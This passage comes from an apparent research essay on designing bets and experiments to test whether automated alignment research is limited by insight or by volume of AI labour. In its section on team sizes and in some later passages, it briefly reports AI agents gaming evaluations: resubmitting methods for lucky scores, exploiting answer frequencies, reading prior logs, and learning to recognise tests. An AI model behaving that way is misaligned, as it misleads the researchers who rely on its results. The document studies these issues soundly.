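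A question with a negative score can still be worth keeping if one participant would learn a lot from it. The score shows that the dispute is about what the answer would mean, which the collaborators could argue about directly.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group expected the other to learn, by combining one group's changes of belief with the other group's probability that the answer would be yes. On replication and shutdown, the median value for sceptics was about 120 times as large with the concerned group's probabilities as with the sceptics' own. In effect, the concerned group expected the sceptics to change their minds much more than the sceptics themselves expected. Questions with a difference like that are good candidates for a bet.

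### When the stated probabilities mislead

All these formulas use the participants' numbers as given, but participants may not have the same event in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system holding out against governments, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that technically meets the criteria. They seem to disagree about what a yes would mean, but they would react identically to the same event. One 2023 participant called one of their own forecasts "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who was judging.

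"Will AI agents solve an open problem in alignment?" has the same defect. Someone who thinks insight is the limit might imagine a tidy result on a toy model, while someone who thinks volume is the limit might imagine a method that laboratories adopt. Describing several specific results and asking both people how each result would change their minds fixes this.

The word "if" is ambiguous too. Suppose the question is what would happen if a laboratory gave its automated researchers ten times as much computing power. One participant might consider only the effect of the extra computing, while another might take the decision as a sign that the laboratory was stuck or that its agents were doing unusually well. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered the second way. Either reading can work, but both sides have to use the same one.

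A view may also have no clear prediction of its own. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an adversarial collaboration about theories of consciousness, explains that an experiment often tests one theory more directly than its rivals. Predictions from the rival theories then depend on extra assumptions, so confidence in them is low. The insight view implies a 10% chance of solving the hard problem only if the problem really needs a new idea. If its supporters are only half sure of that, and would otherwise expect 70% like everyone else, their honest forecast is 40%. The likelihood ratio for a yes then falls from 7 to 1.75, and the expected information falls from 0.30 bits to 0.07.

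Insight supporters usually object that a solved problem was one of the tractable ones, and this also weakens a test. If a supporter would raise the objection after any success, their view never implied that success was unlikely, so the real likelihood ratio was close to 1, whatever number they wrote down.

The changes of mind that participants commit to in advance can reveal this. If Ines says that a success would move her from 20% to 25%, her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.33. But the probabilities she accepted imply a ratio of 7, which should move her to 64%. She has to change one set of numbers before the experiment starts.

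### Ten questions that count as two

A collaboration will usually register several questions. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the answers are independent of each other, assuming a particular view is right. This is unlikely because many answers depend on general AI capability, so one strong new model can turn many of them to yes at once.

Suppose the collaborators ask whether agents will solve each of ten alignment problems by the end of 2027. Both sides agree that each problem has an 80% chance of being solved if a much stronger model comes out by then, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the model will come out, which the insight side gives a 20% chance and the volume side 80%. Their overall forecasts for each problem are therefore 24% and 66%, so a single yes favours the volume view by 2.75 to 1. Ten yeses favour it by only 4 to 1, because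 they would mean that the stronger model had almost certainly come out, and the volume side thought that four times as likely as the insight side did. Multiplying the ten separate ratios together would wrongly give about 25,000 to 1.

A standard rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If every pair of n answers has a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

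independent answers. In this example ρ is about 0.4, so ten questions count as roughly two. Adding more hardly helps, since with that correlation even a thousand questions would count as fewer than three.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how their questions were related, so they don't know what participants would believe if several surprising events all happened. McCaslin and colleagues did ask, by having forecasters estimate the probability of various combinations of answers to four questions, such as yes to two and no to the others, and the risk of extinction if each combination occurred. Four questions have sixteen combinations of answers, which take a lot of work to judge. For two questions, it is enough to ask how likely a yes to the second would be after a yes to the first, and after a no, assuming each view in turn.

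### Holding capability fixed

The ten problems have a worse defect than correlation. Even the 4 to 1 ratio is evidence about which side is better at predicting new models, not about what limits alignment research. Both sides put the chance of a solution at 80% if the stronger model comes out and 10% if it doesn't, so once we know whether it came out, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the expected information is zero. The question looked moderately good, with 0.13 bits, but all of that information was about whether the model would come out.

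Suppose instead that both sides gave forecasts conditional on the stronger model appearing, with the insight side at 20% and the volume side at 80%. If the model appeared, the question would score 0.28 bits, because the two sides would disagree about what capable agents can do with an alignment problem.

The collaborators can build this into a forecast question by choosing a measure of capability and dividing it into bands. Each side gives a probability for every band, and only the forecast for the band that AI reaches by the deadline counts. If the observer gives the stronger model a 50% chance and expects to learn nothing from the other band, the expected information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.14.

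The measure held fixed must not include anything the two sides dispute. A score for mathematics or programming is suitable, but one for research taste is not, because someone who thinks insight is scarce may expect that score in particular to stay low. Holding it fixed would remove the difference the collaborators want to observe.

An experiment with one named model doesn't need bands, because the model's capability is the same whichever view is right. The two sides can also give the same agents two problems, one that both sides call routine and one that only the insight side calls hard, and bet on the difference in progress. A stronger model should do better on both, so the difference depends less on general ability. This works only if the agents don't reach the maximum score on the routine problem, since the difference would then mainly reflect how well they did on the hard one.

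If another shared cause, such as a laboratory's budget or access rules, could determine several answers at once, the collaborators should fix that as well or count those questions as one.

### Deciding whether to accept a question

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers looked for cases that would produce a false yes or a false no, asked whether anyone could resolve the question in practice, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer too unlikely. Together with the calculations above, their practice suggests these tests:

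- For an observer at even odds, is the expected information at least 0.1 bits? This is a reasonable minimum for an experiment that costs money. Probabilities of 20% and 60% pass, at 0.12 bits, but 40% and 70% do not.
- If both views make the same answer nearly certain, can a different threshold fix that? If not, register the question only if it is free to answer.
- Do both sides agree on which view a yes would support, and do the changes of mind they promise match their probabilities?
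- Do they give the same ruling on a few invented borderline cases, including one that meets the wording but misses the point?
- Do their probabilities still differ when AI capability is held fixed?
- Would the answer still be informative to someone who already knew the answers to the questions accepted so far?
- Can a named person resolve it by the deadline with evidence they will actually be able to get?

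## Experiments whose results the two views predict differently

Five experiments could help distinguish the two views. Each answers a yes-or-no question, with one probability of a yes if the insight-bottleneck view is right and another if the volume-bottleneck view is right. These probabilities are illustrative and don't come from any researcher or published source, so collaborators should replace them with their own. Each experiment uses one named AI model throughout, so that the release of a new model can't determine the result.

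### Timing teams of different sizes

Teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents start from the same point on the same problem, and the collaborators record how long each team takes to reach a fixed score. If the time is proportional to N^(−λ), where N is the number of agents, a λ of 0.2 makes 64 agents 2.3 times as fast as one, a λ of 0.5 makes them 8 times as fast, and a λ of 0.75 makes them about 23 times as fast.

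One run per team size isn't enough. If success arrives at random, as in the rare-draw model, the standard deviation of the time to success is about equal to its mean. With one run of each team, the standard error of the estimate of λ is then about 0.4. Five runs of each reduce it to about 0.15, which is enough to distinguish a λ of 0.2 from one of 0.75. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour in April. At that price, five runs of all four teams would cost about $165,000 per problem if one agent needs 100 hours and λ is 0.5.

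Large teams can also reach the target score through luck or shortcuts. In the August study, 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted to try for a luckier score. Sixty-four agents can make many more such attempts than one, and they are more likely to find shortcuts. On the mathematics data in April, an agent found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it could score well without solving the research problem. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. It is safer to measure how long teams take to reach the target on test questions whose scores the agents never see, and to count a team as successful only if its method also passes on a second hidden set.

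The experiment's result also depends on how well the agents share their work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted results, the agents closed 17.1% of the sycophancy gap instead of 23.3%, though they tried this only once. A badly designed forum could make λ look low on any problem, so both sides should approve the setup.

On a problem with an automatic score, both sides would probably expect a fairly high λ. If the chance that λ is at least 0.5 is 60% on the insight view and 75% on the volume view, an observer who gives the two views even odds expects to learn only 0.02 bits about which is right. The collaborators should therefore run the same teams on a problem that the insight side considers hard and that experts have to judge. Each team would submit its best report at set times, and experts who don't know the team's size would decide whether the report meets a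 standard written beforehand. The chances that λ is at least 0.5 might then be 15% and 60%, and the observer would expect to learn 0.16 bits.

A λ above 0.5 on the expert-judged problem would count against the insight view. The volume view would be in trouble if λ was high on the scored problem but close to zero on the expert-judged one. But a low λ could mislead if the agents are copies that all begin with the same idea, because different starting directions might have raised it. If no team meets the standard, there is no λ to report. The collaborators should count that as a no and record it separately, since it suggests that success is rare, not that extra workers don't help.

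### Expert direction against extra computing

Researchers' ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage, but the agents were tested only on problems with benchmarks, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. A fairer test would use problems without an automatic score and let researchers change their ideas as they went.

The collaborators would choose four such problems and recruit 24 experts. Each expert would spend 40 hours directing one team of agents. Another 24 teams would work without an expert and choose their own directions. In each group, half the teams would have one agent and half would have sixteen. Every team would get 48 hours of running time, spread over two weeks so that the experts could see results as they arrive and respond. The experiment would cost about $575,000 before grading, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers and Wen and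 colleagues' cost per agent-hour.

One AI model then rewrites all 48 reports in the same format, to hide who directed the work. Graders compare pairs of reports on the same problem and say which made more progress. Expert direction or extra computing counts as helping if, in at least two-thirds of pairs, graders prefer the report that had it. If it made no difference, a figure that high would occur by chance only about one time in forty.

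Graders should not reward novelty for its own sake. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the novelty score of the best method rose from 42 to 66 for power seeking and from 39 to 64 for sycophancy. In open-ended audits, the novel method worked much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The main question is whether extra computing helps more than expert direction. The illustrative probability of a yes is 20% if the insight view is right and 70% if the volume view is right. For someone who starts at 50% on each view, the answer would provide an expected 0.19 bits of information about which is right. The table divides yes and no into six outcomes and shows how far each should move that person from 50%.

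| Outcome | Insight view | Volume view | Belief in volume view afterwards | What each side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only extra computing helps | 8% | 42% | 84% | Insight side: expert direction added little on problems it had accepted as hard |
| Both help, computing more | 12% | 28% | 70% | Insight side: labour can outweigh expert direction. Volume side: direction still matters |
| Both help, direction more | 20% | 8% | 29% | Volume side: sixteen times the labour did not replace expert direction |
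| Only direction helps | 30% | 5% | 14% | Volume side: extra agents added little on problems of this kind |
| Neither helps | 5% | 7% | 58% | Both: neither direction nor labour had a large effect at this scale |
| No report meets the minimum standard | 25% | 10% | 29% | Volume side: this much labour was not enough. Insight side: its experts' direction was not enough either |

The six outcomes together provide 0.23 bits of information. If both factors help, a direct comparison between sixteen agents without an expert and one agent with an expert shows which helped more. A result of "neither helps" would not rule out a useful but moderate effect, because with 48 reports the experiment would usually detect an effect only if the better reports won about three-quarters of their pairs.

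The insight side can always say that the experts weren't good enough. Chen and colleagues say of their own study that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives. The insight side should therefore nominate the experts. If it can't name 24 people whose direction it expects to matter, it should name fewer or admit that the experiment doesn't test its view.

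### Trying the agents' methods on a production model

Agents could use small open models to find training methods that reduce twenty alignment failures. The collaborators would pick one method for each failure using a rule registered in advance, and a developer would apply all twenty to a leading production model. A method would count as working if the improvement was clearly larger than the noise and closed at least half as large a share of the gap to a perfect score as it did on the small model.

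Neither of Anthropic's production tests answers this question. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had adapted their one method badly, so the registered plan should allow a fixed number of days for adapting each method. Chen and colleagues' agents searched for training data using the production-grade model itself, so nothing had to transfer from a smaller one. Chen and colleagues also had teams of twelve agents work directly on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters for a week each, which reduced all ten failures together. If agents can search on large models directly, poor transfer from small ones makes automated research more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

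The question is whether at least ten of the twenty methods work. If the insight view gives this a probability of 35% and the volume view gives it 60%, the expected information about which view is right is 0.05 bits. This is low because many people on the insight side already accept that agents can fix failures that researchers know how to measure. The result would be strong evidence against their view only if most of the methods worked and the list included failures they had called deep. It would be strong evidence against the volume view if fewer than five methods worked but most human methods chosen by the same rule did. Without that comparison, a low success rate might only mean that results on small models rarely carry over.

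The test could understate or overstate how many methods work. A finished production model may have so little room for improvement that good methods seem useless, so the developer should use a version from before most of its alignment training. A method might also appear to work because it taught the model to recognise tests. Chen and colleagues rejected such methods in their work on larger models. Even without these problems, testing twenty methods gives only a rough estimate. If exactly ten work, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

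### Rediscovering a known advance

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity. His colleague Zahavy had just predicted that it would fail, arguing in the position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at them. Zahavy's prediction is an unusually testable form of the claim that AI can't supply large ideas, since one clean success would refute it.

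*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a survey of early attempts written for a Chinese newspaper, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually failed and mostly imitated the language of its period. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. That thought experiment was a large part of the insight behind general relativity, so a correct answer would have shown much less than one the model reached without the hint.

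Knowledge from after the cutoff also leaks in easily. One of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard version of the underlying model "includes some post-1900 data", and describes a separate version trained without it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931 and filtered out anachronisms, but the model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents can cause such leaks, as can modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge the model's replies while training it to hold conversations, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits.

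No simple measurement shows that a model is free of leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well historical models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Much worse prediction of later text, which one might expect from a clean model, doesn't rule out leaks. Levine and colleagues' model has one of the highest ratios in the comparison, 1.41, even though they found leaks in it.

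Historical models are also weak. Most old text comes from scans. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. In early 2026, Levine and colleagues' models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to examples. The researchers estimated that they could gather enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Both sides would expect such a model to miss general relativity, so they would learn almost nothing from its failure.

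A stronger modern model already knows the answer, and telling it to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't work reliably. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *ExAnte*, on tasks that included predicting scientific publications. Another approach is to disguise the question, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues did in *AInstein* by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their usual terminology. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that disguising a question can fail. The study described pairs of rival scientific explanations to an open model and asked which one was a reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised ones, where chance would give 50%. Even with the names disguised, it got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the theory from its algebra.

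Invented worlds avoid the problem of remembered history. ARIA, a British research funding agency, gives AI agents simulated worlds with hidden rules and scores how well they discover the rules. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes this as a test of whether models can infer new rules or only recombine what they have seen. ARIA reported that in early runs, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. A bigger limitation for this dispute is that the designers have to think of the rules themselves, so finding one may not require a new concept.

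Recent research is better test material than century-old physics, because a strong model's training cutoff may fall before the answer was available. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends taking difficult questions with known answers from research completed after a model's cutoff. If the idea is several years old, researchers can train a separate model for each year, as *SciTBERT* (2026) does with scientific papers and patents. Those models are small, however, and don't generate proposals. Researchers can test stronger models on unpublished work. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, a group of mathematicians gave AI models intermediate results from their own papers before putting those papers online.

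Alignment researchers could do the same with ten conceptual advances they have completed but not yet published. Someone who doesn't know the answers should write the questions, to avoid hints. The agents may read the general literature, but nobody should tell them which earlier papers matter. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) presents a test with 17,000 examples in which models predict a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it draws on. That test is useful for measuring how well models combine ideas, but choosing which ideas to combine can be most of the insight.

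The agents make 1,000 attempts at each question, and other agents pick the twenty they judge best. The collaborators then check whether any of the attempts contains the hidden idea, and whether any of the chosen twenty does. The gap between the two success rates shows how often the agents produce the idea but fail to recognise it. The collaborators also have to count false claims. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share γ of a model's plausible new claims is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false claim. If 1% are true, it makes one discovery for every 99 false claims.

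The test is whether the agents find and select at least three of the ten ideas. The probability of this is 5% on the insight view and 35% on the volume view, so the expected information is 0.11 bits. Success would count against the insight view if its proponents had agreed beforehand that the ideas were of the kind they call breakthroughs. If none of the 10,000 attempts contained any of the ideas, proponents of the volume view would have to accept that the average chance of an attempt containing one was probably below 3 in 10,000. The test could mislead mainly because the ideas available from ten willing research teams may be modest, and finding them wouldn't show that agents could make a much larger conceptual leap.

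### Open problems in alignment theory with checkable answers

A few open problems in alignment are precise enough to settle with a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states one, a conjecture based on Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. The conjecture applies this principle to reversible circuits, which take 3n bits as input and output 3n bits from which the input can always be recovered.

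A circuit has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and a random circuit sends each to an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2^(−n), so we would expect about 2^n such cases. Having none would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with property P, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

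The Alignment Research Center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and said that its confidence in its overall agenda depended at least partly on the conjecture. The center wants to find explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment, an approach that may fail if networks can behave in striking ways for no explainable reason. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet that "attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on". Insight supporters who share that opinion could not easily dismiss the conjecture as a side issue.

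As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves only that an additional assumption would strengthen it. Refuting the conjecture outright would be especially hard because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, since the conjecture would hold if every true statement that a circuit has property P had a short proof. The terms of the bet therefore have to specify whether a refutation that relies on an unproved assumption counts, and which assumptions are acceptable.

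The collaborators would need about five problems. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes a research agenda that includes impossibility results about how AI systems learn. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists work on the mathematical foundations of agency and on how to stop a system from losing its aims when it modifies itself. Much of this work would need an exact statement before anyone could bet on it. Before betting, the two sides should write each statement in Lean and agree that it matches what they mean.

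They should also record every attempt, and run all of them before announcing any success. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. thezvi describes how other models solved one of the same ten problems once people pointed them at it. A solution is weaker evidence if people already knew that the problem was within reach.

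The experiment tests whether agents settle at least one of five alignment problems, with 100 attempts at each and a budget of $300 per attempt. If the probabilities of success under the two views are 25% and 45%, the result is expected to give 0.03 bits of information about which view is right. Success would be only weak evidence against the insight view, because people supplied the exact statement of the problem, which may have been the hard part. A solution that introduced a concept alignment theorists then used would be stronger evidence, but that outcome needs its own forecast. By August 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 problems in a collection by the research group Epoch AI. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), Epoch judged that all three solutions applied known techniques and introduced no new theory. The result would count against the volume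 view if the agents failed on all five alignment problems but solved several mathematical problems of similar age and difficulty.

A harder version would give agents only an informal aim, such as Gowers's principle, and ask them to write the conjecture. Theorists chosen by the insight side would compare the agents' conjectures with unpublished human ones, without knowing which were which, and say which they would most like to see settled. If the chance that they prefer an agent's conjecture is 5% on the insight view and 30% on the volume view, the expected information rises to 0.09 bits. However, the result would again depend on expert judgement.

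### Why the most telling problems are hard to grade

Both sides now expect agents to do well on problems with a reliable score. They disagree more about problems where nobody can tell right away whether an attempt has helped, because agents then have to choose good directions and people have to recognise good results.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment has so many of these problems. Capabilities researchers can usually measure the ability they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does. They have to test something else, such as honesty in a laboratory setting, and then judge how much they can infer from the result about the real system. Experts can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light,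 until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If experts make a similar mistake about whether an AI system is safe, they may find out only after deployment.

Unreliable grading can hide a large effect. Suppose sixteen-agent teams make more progress in 90% of pairs, but each grader picks the better report only 68% of the time. The graders will then prefer the larger teams in about 64% of pairs, below the two-thirds threshold in the direction experiment. If three graders judge each pair and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 76% of the time and prefers the larger teams in about 71% of pairs. Adding graders doesn't help if they all share a mistaken assumption.

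Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of problem with known answers. The first is completed research that postdates the model's training cutoff. In one version, agents receive the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a finished project, and the collaborators compare the agents' next steps with what the researchers did. The second is a question that specialists can answer reliably but non-specialists can't. Non-specialists grade the agents' work, and the specialists' answers show how often the graders were wrong.

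Both kinds make grading more reliable by using problems that someone can already solve. This is a drawback because many people on the insight side are worried about ideas that nobody has had yet. The direction experiment could use two problems with hidden answers and two open problems. The hidden answers would show how far to trust the graders on the open problems, provided the graders don't know which are which.

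### Which experiments to run first

The costs and times below are rough estimates that include grading, and the experiments are in order of expected information.

| Experiment | Expected information | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert direction against extra computing | 0.19 bits | $650,000 | 4–6 months |
| Team sizes, on an expert-judged problem | 0.16 bits | $200,000 | 2–3 months |
| Rediscovery of unpublished ideas | 0.11 bits | $100,000 | 3–4 months |
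| Transfer to a production model | 0.05 bits | Depends on the developer | 6–12 months |
| Five open problems in alignment theory | 0.03 bits | $150,000 | 1–2 months |

The rediscovery experiment gives the most information for the money, if researchers are willing to lend their unpublished ideas. It is also a good first experiment because it tests whether graders can recognise a correct idea. If they can't, the collaborators should improve the grading before they spend $650,000 on the direction experiment. The team-size experiment can run at the same time on a different problem.

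The transfer test is worth running mainly if a developer already plans to try the agents' methods, because then the collaborators only have to register their predictions and the rule for choosing methods. The test on open problems is the easiest to grade and the quickest to run, but both sides could accept a solution without changing their minds unless they had also bet on who would come up with the next conjecture.

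## Forecast questions about the alignment field itself

Collaborators can also register predictions about the alignment field itself. This takes far fewer resources than an experiment, but nobody controls the conditions, so the results are harder to interpret. Sociologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether insight or volume limits progress in other sciences, and the flaws they found in each other's studies are a useful guide to writing forecast questions.

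### Whether ordinary scientists matter

According to the Ortega hypothesis, average scientists contribute a great deal to progress because major advances draw on a mass of minor work. It is named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that mediocre people had done much of the work of experimental science. The rival "Newton hypothesis" is that progress comes from a small elite whose members mostly build on each other's work.

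Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, favored the Newton hypothesis. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to Nintil's essay *Newton hypothesis*, researchers at nine leading departments made up 21% of physicists but received 60% of the citations, and those with at least one award made up 26% and received 70%. Cole and Cole tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists.

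Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on about 870,000 papers from 2003. In all four broad areas of science, highly cited papers relied more on other highly cited papers than less cited papers did. Authors might have been citing papers because they were already famous, so the researchers looked separately at references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have a reputation, and found nearly the same pattern.

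The main objection is that citations show what authors acknowledged, which may differ from what they needed. Bornmann and colleagues concede that top papers also cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. A bigger problem for the alignment dispute is that concentrated credit is compatible with both views. If breakthroughs are rare and come by chance, a few papers will get most of the credit, but doubling the number of scientists will still double the number of breakthroughs.

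A better test is to see what happens when the number of scientists changes. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) did this using a boom and bust in the hiring of American physics professors between 1963 and 1975. The share of each year's recruits who published something that others cited within three years stayed roughly constant, so the number of contributors rose and fell in proportion to hiring. This result contradicted the suggestion in the 1972 paper, which Stephen Cole had co-written, that physics could shrink without loss. But a single citation is weak evidence of a contribution. According to Nintil, 45% of those hired from 1963 to 1965 received no citations over eleven years, and only 25% received five or more in any of the periods studied.

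### What happens when a leader dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' subfields to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

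After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was largest for outsiders' papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, which increased by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Hardly any of the stars had controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had simply been reluctant to challenge them.

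The total number of papers in these subfields barely changed, so someone on the insight side could take this as evidence that direction matters more than volume. But the outsiders did not publish more overall; they moved from other subfields, which may have lost good work as a result. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, and by one measure of disruption, the newcomers did not appear to have overturned earlier work.

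Alignment is a small field in which a few people have done much to define the hard part of the problem. If it behaves like these subfields, extra labour will mostly go into existing programmes while newcomers hesitate to challenge them. Outsiders in those subfields took about five years to make up for the collaborators' lost output, so a two-year forecast could easily miss a similar shift in alignment.

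### Small teams and large fields

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. The published version covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They used a disruption index, which is

(a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. A high score means that later authors treat the paper as a new starting point. Small teams scored higher, and large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas.

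The index has a flaw that weakens this apparent support for the insight view. Suppose a, b and c are 30, 10 and 60, which gives a score of 0.2. If the paper had also cited a popular paper that 200 other later works cite, c would be 260 and the score would be 0.07, although the paper's contribution would be the same. Large teams cite more references. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes the whole disadvantage of large teams to this, and finds that disruption increases with team size on a different version of the index. An earlier reanalysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), also found a slight increase after adjusting for such factors, but the difference between teams of two and twenty-five was only 0.09 standard deviations, about the level of noise. Team size is therefore a poor basis for either side's forecasts about alignment.

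Field size is more relevant, because AI could greatly increase the number of alignment papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They predicted that the best-known papers would keep their position when a field publishes very many papers, because overloaded readers fall back on work they recognise and new ideas compete for attention. When a subject grew from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000, the year-to-year correlation in the ranking of its fifty most-cited papers rose from 0.25 to 0.74, and the share of new papers that were highly disruptive fell from 8.8% to 0.6%.

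The number of highly disruptive papers can rise even as their share falls. Those percentages imply about 88 such papers a year in the small field and 600 in the large one. The large field therefore published a hundred times as many papers but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, between the values the two sides would expect. The true value may be higher, since the study used the same flawed index.

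The main alternative explanation is that fields settle down with age, since they also grow as they age. Chu and Evans can't rule this out directly in their *Supplementary Information*. With the calendar year held fixed, ten times as many papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing did. They also admit that a stable list of famous papers needn't mean stagnation. Few people would call molecular biology stagnant, yet its most-cited paper dates from 1976 and has led the list every year since 1982.

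If alignment follows this pattern, researchers would keep citing the same few agendas even after a surge of AI-written papers. The cause could be that nobody had time to notice the good papers, though the result would look like a shortage of insight.

### David Africa's forecasts

Africa's essay of 14 March 2026 is a rare published set of dated forecasts about alignment research itself. It divides the work into four kinds:

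| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running an evaluation from a written plan | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months for most alignment tasks |
| Open-ended technical work | Adapting a known method to a new setting | Agents can handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027, if recent trends continue |
| Formalisation | Turning a vague worry about deception into a precise test | About twice as productive, with no step change within 18 months |
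| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

As of December 2026, the forecast about execution looks right or nearly right, given what Chen and colleagues' agents did in the August study. Africa also tentatively expected well-specified mathematics to lag behind machine learning by six to twelve months, but that forecast looks wrong after the proofs of October and November.

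One of the central claims in Africa's essay is that AI won't substantially automate research taste and alignment-specific judgement within eighteen months. Whether this is right depends on the definition of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's results on choosing experiments count against the claim, while Baig and colleagues' results on judging proposals support it. The August study counts against another of Africa's claims, that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, but Africa's argument is mainly about problems without benchmarks.

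The forecast about formalisation, which Africa considers the main bottleneck, is the most useful one for this dispute. Africa says there is hardly any quantitative evidence on it. Collaborators could make it resolvable like this:

In January 2027, the two sides choose five alignment research groups whose leaders say they lack a precise central question. The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2028, at least two of the leaders confirm that most of their group's work now addresses a question that an AI system first stated precisely, working from an informal description. The AI's dated output must be the earliest record of that statement. Three specialists must also compare the AI's version with the group's best human version, without knowing which is which, and at least two must prefer the AI's.

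A yes would count against the insight side, because finding the right question is a large part of what its members think AI cannot do. A no would be only moderate evidence against the volume side, since the groups might not have tried. To rule that out, the leaders should agree to have AI systems generate at least 1,000 candidate questions a year and to read the best fifty.

A later deadline would make this question more informative. By Africa's deadline of September 2027, the chance of a yes might be 3% on the insight view and 12% on the volume view, so an observer who considers the two views equally likely would expect to gain only 0.02 bits from the answer. By the end of 2028 the chances might be 8% and 35%, which would raise the expected gain to 0.08 bits. (These probabilities, like those for the other questions below, are illustrative.) Africa also says that tools that quickly turn a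 formalisation into testable predictions could upset the forecast. If a yes follows the arrival of such tools, the shortage may have been in checking rather than in ideas.

### Whether more labour brings the deep problems closer

The most direct field-level question is whether a large rise in AI labour speeds up progress, as Cole and Meyer asked about physicists. A simple before-and-after comparison would fail, because better models will arrive at the same time as the extra labour. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty by comparing subfields that lost a star with similar ones that didn't. Collaborators can compare two lists of milestones in the same way:

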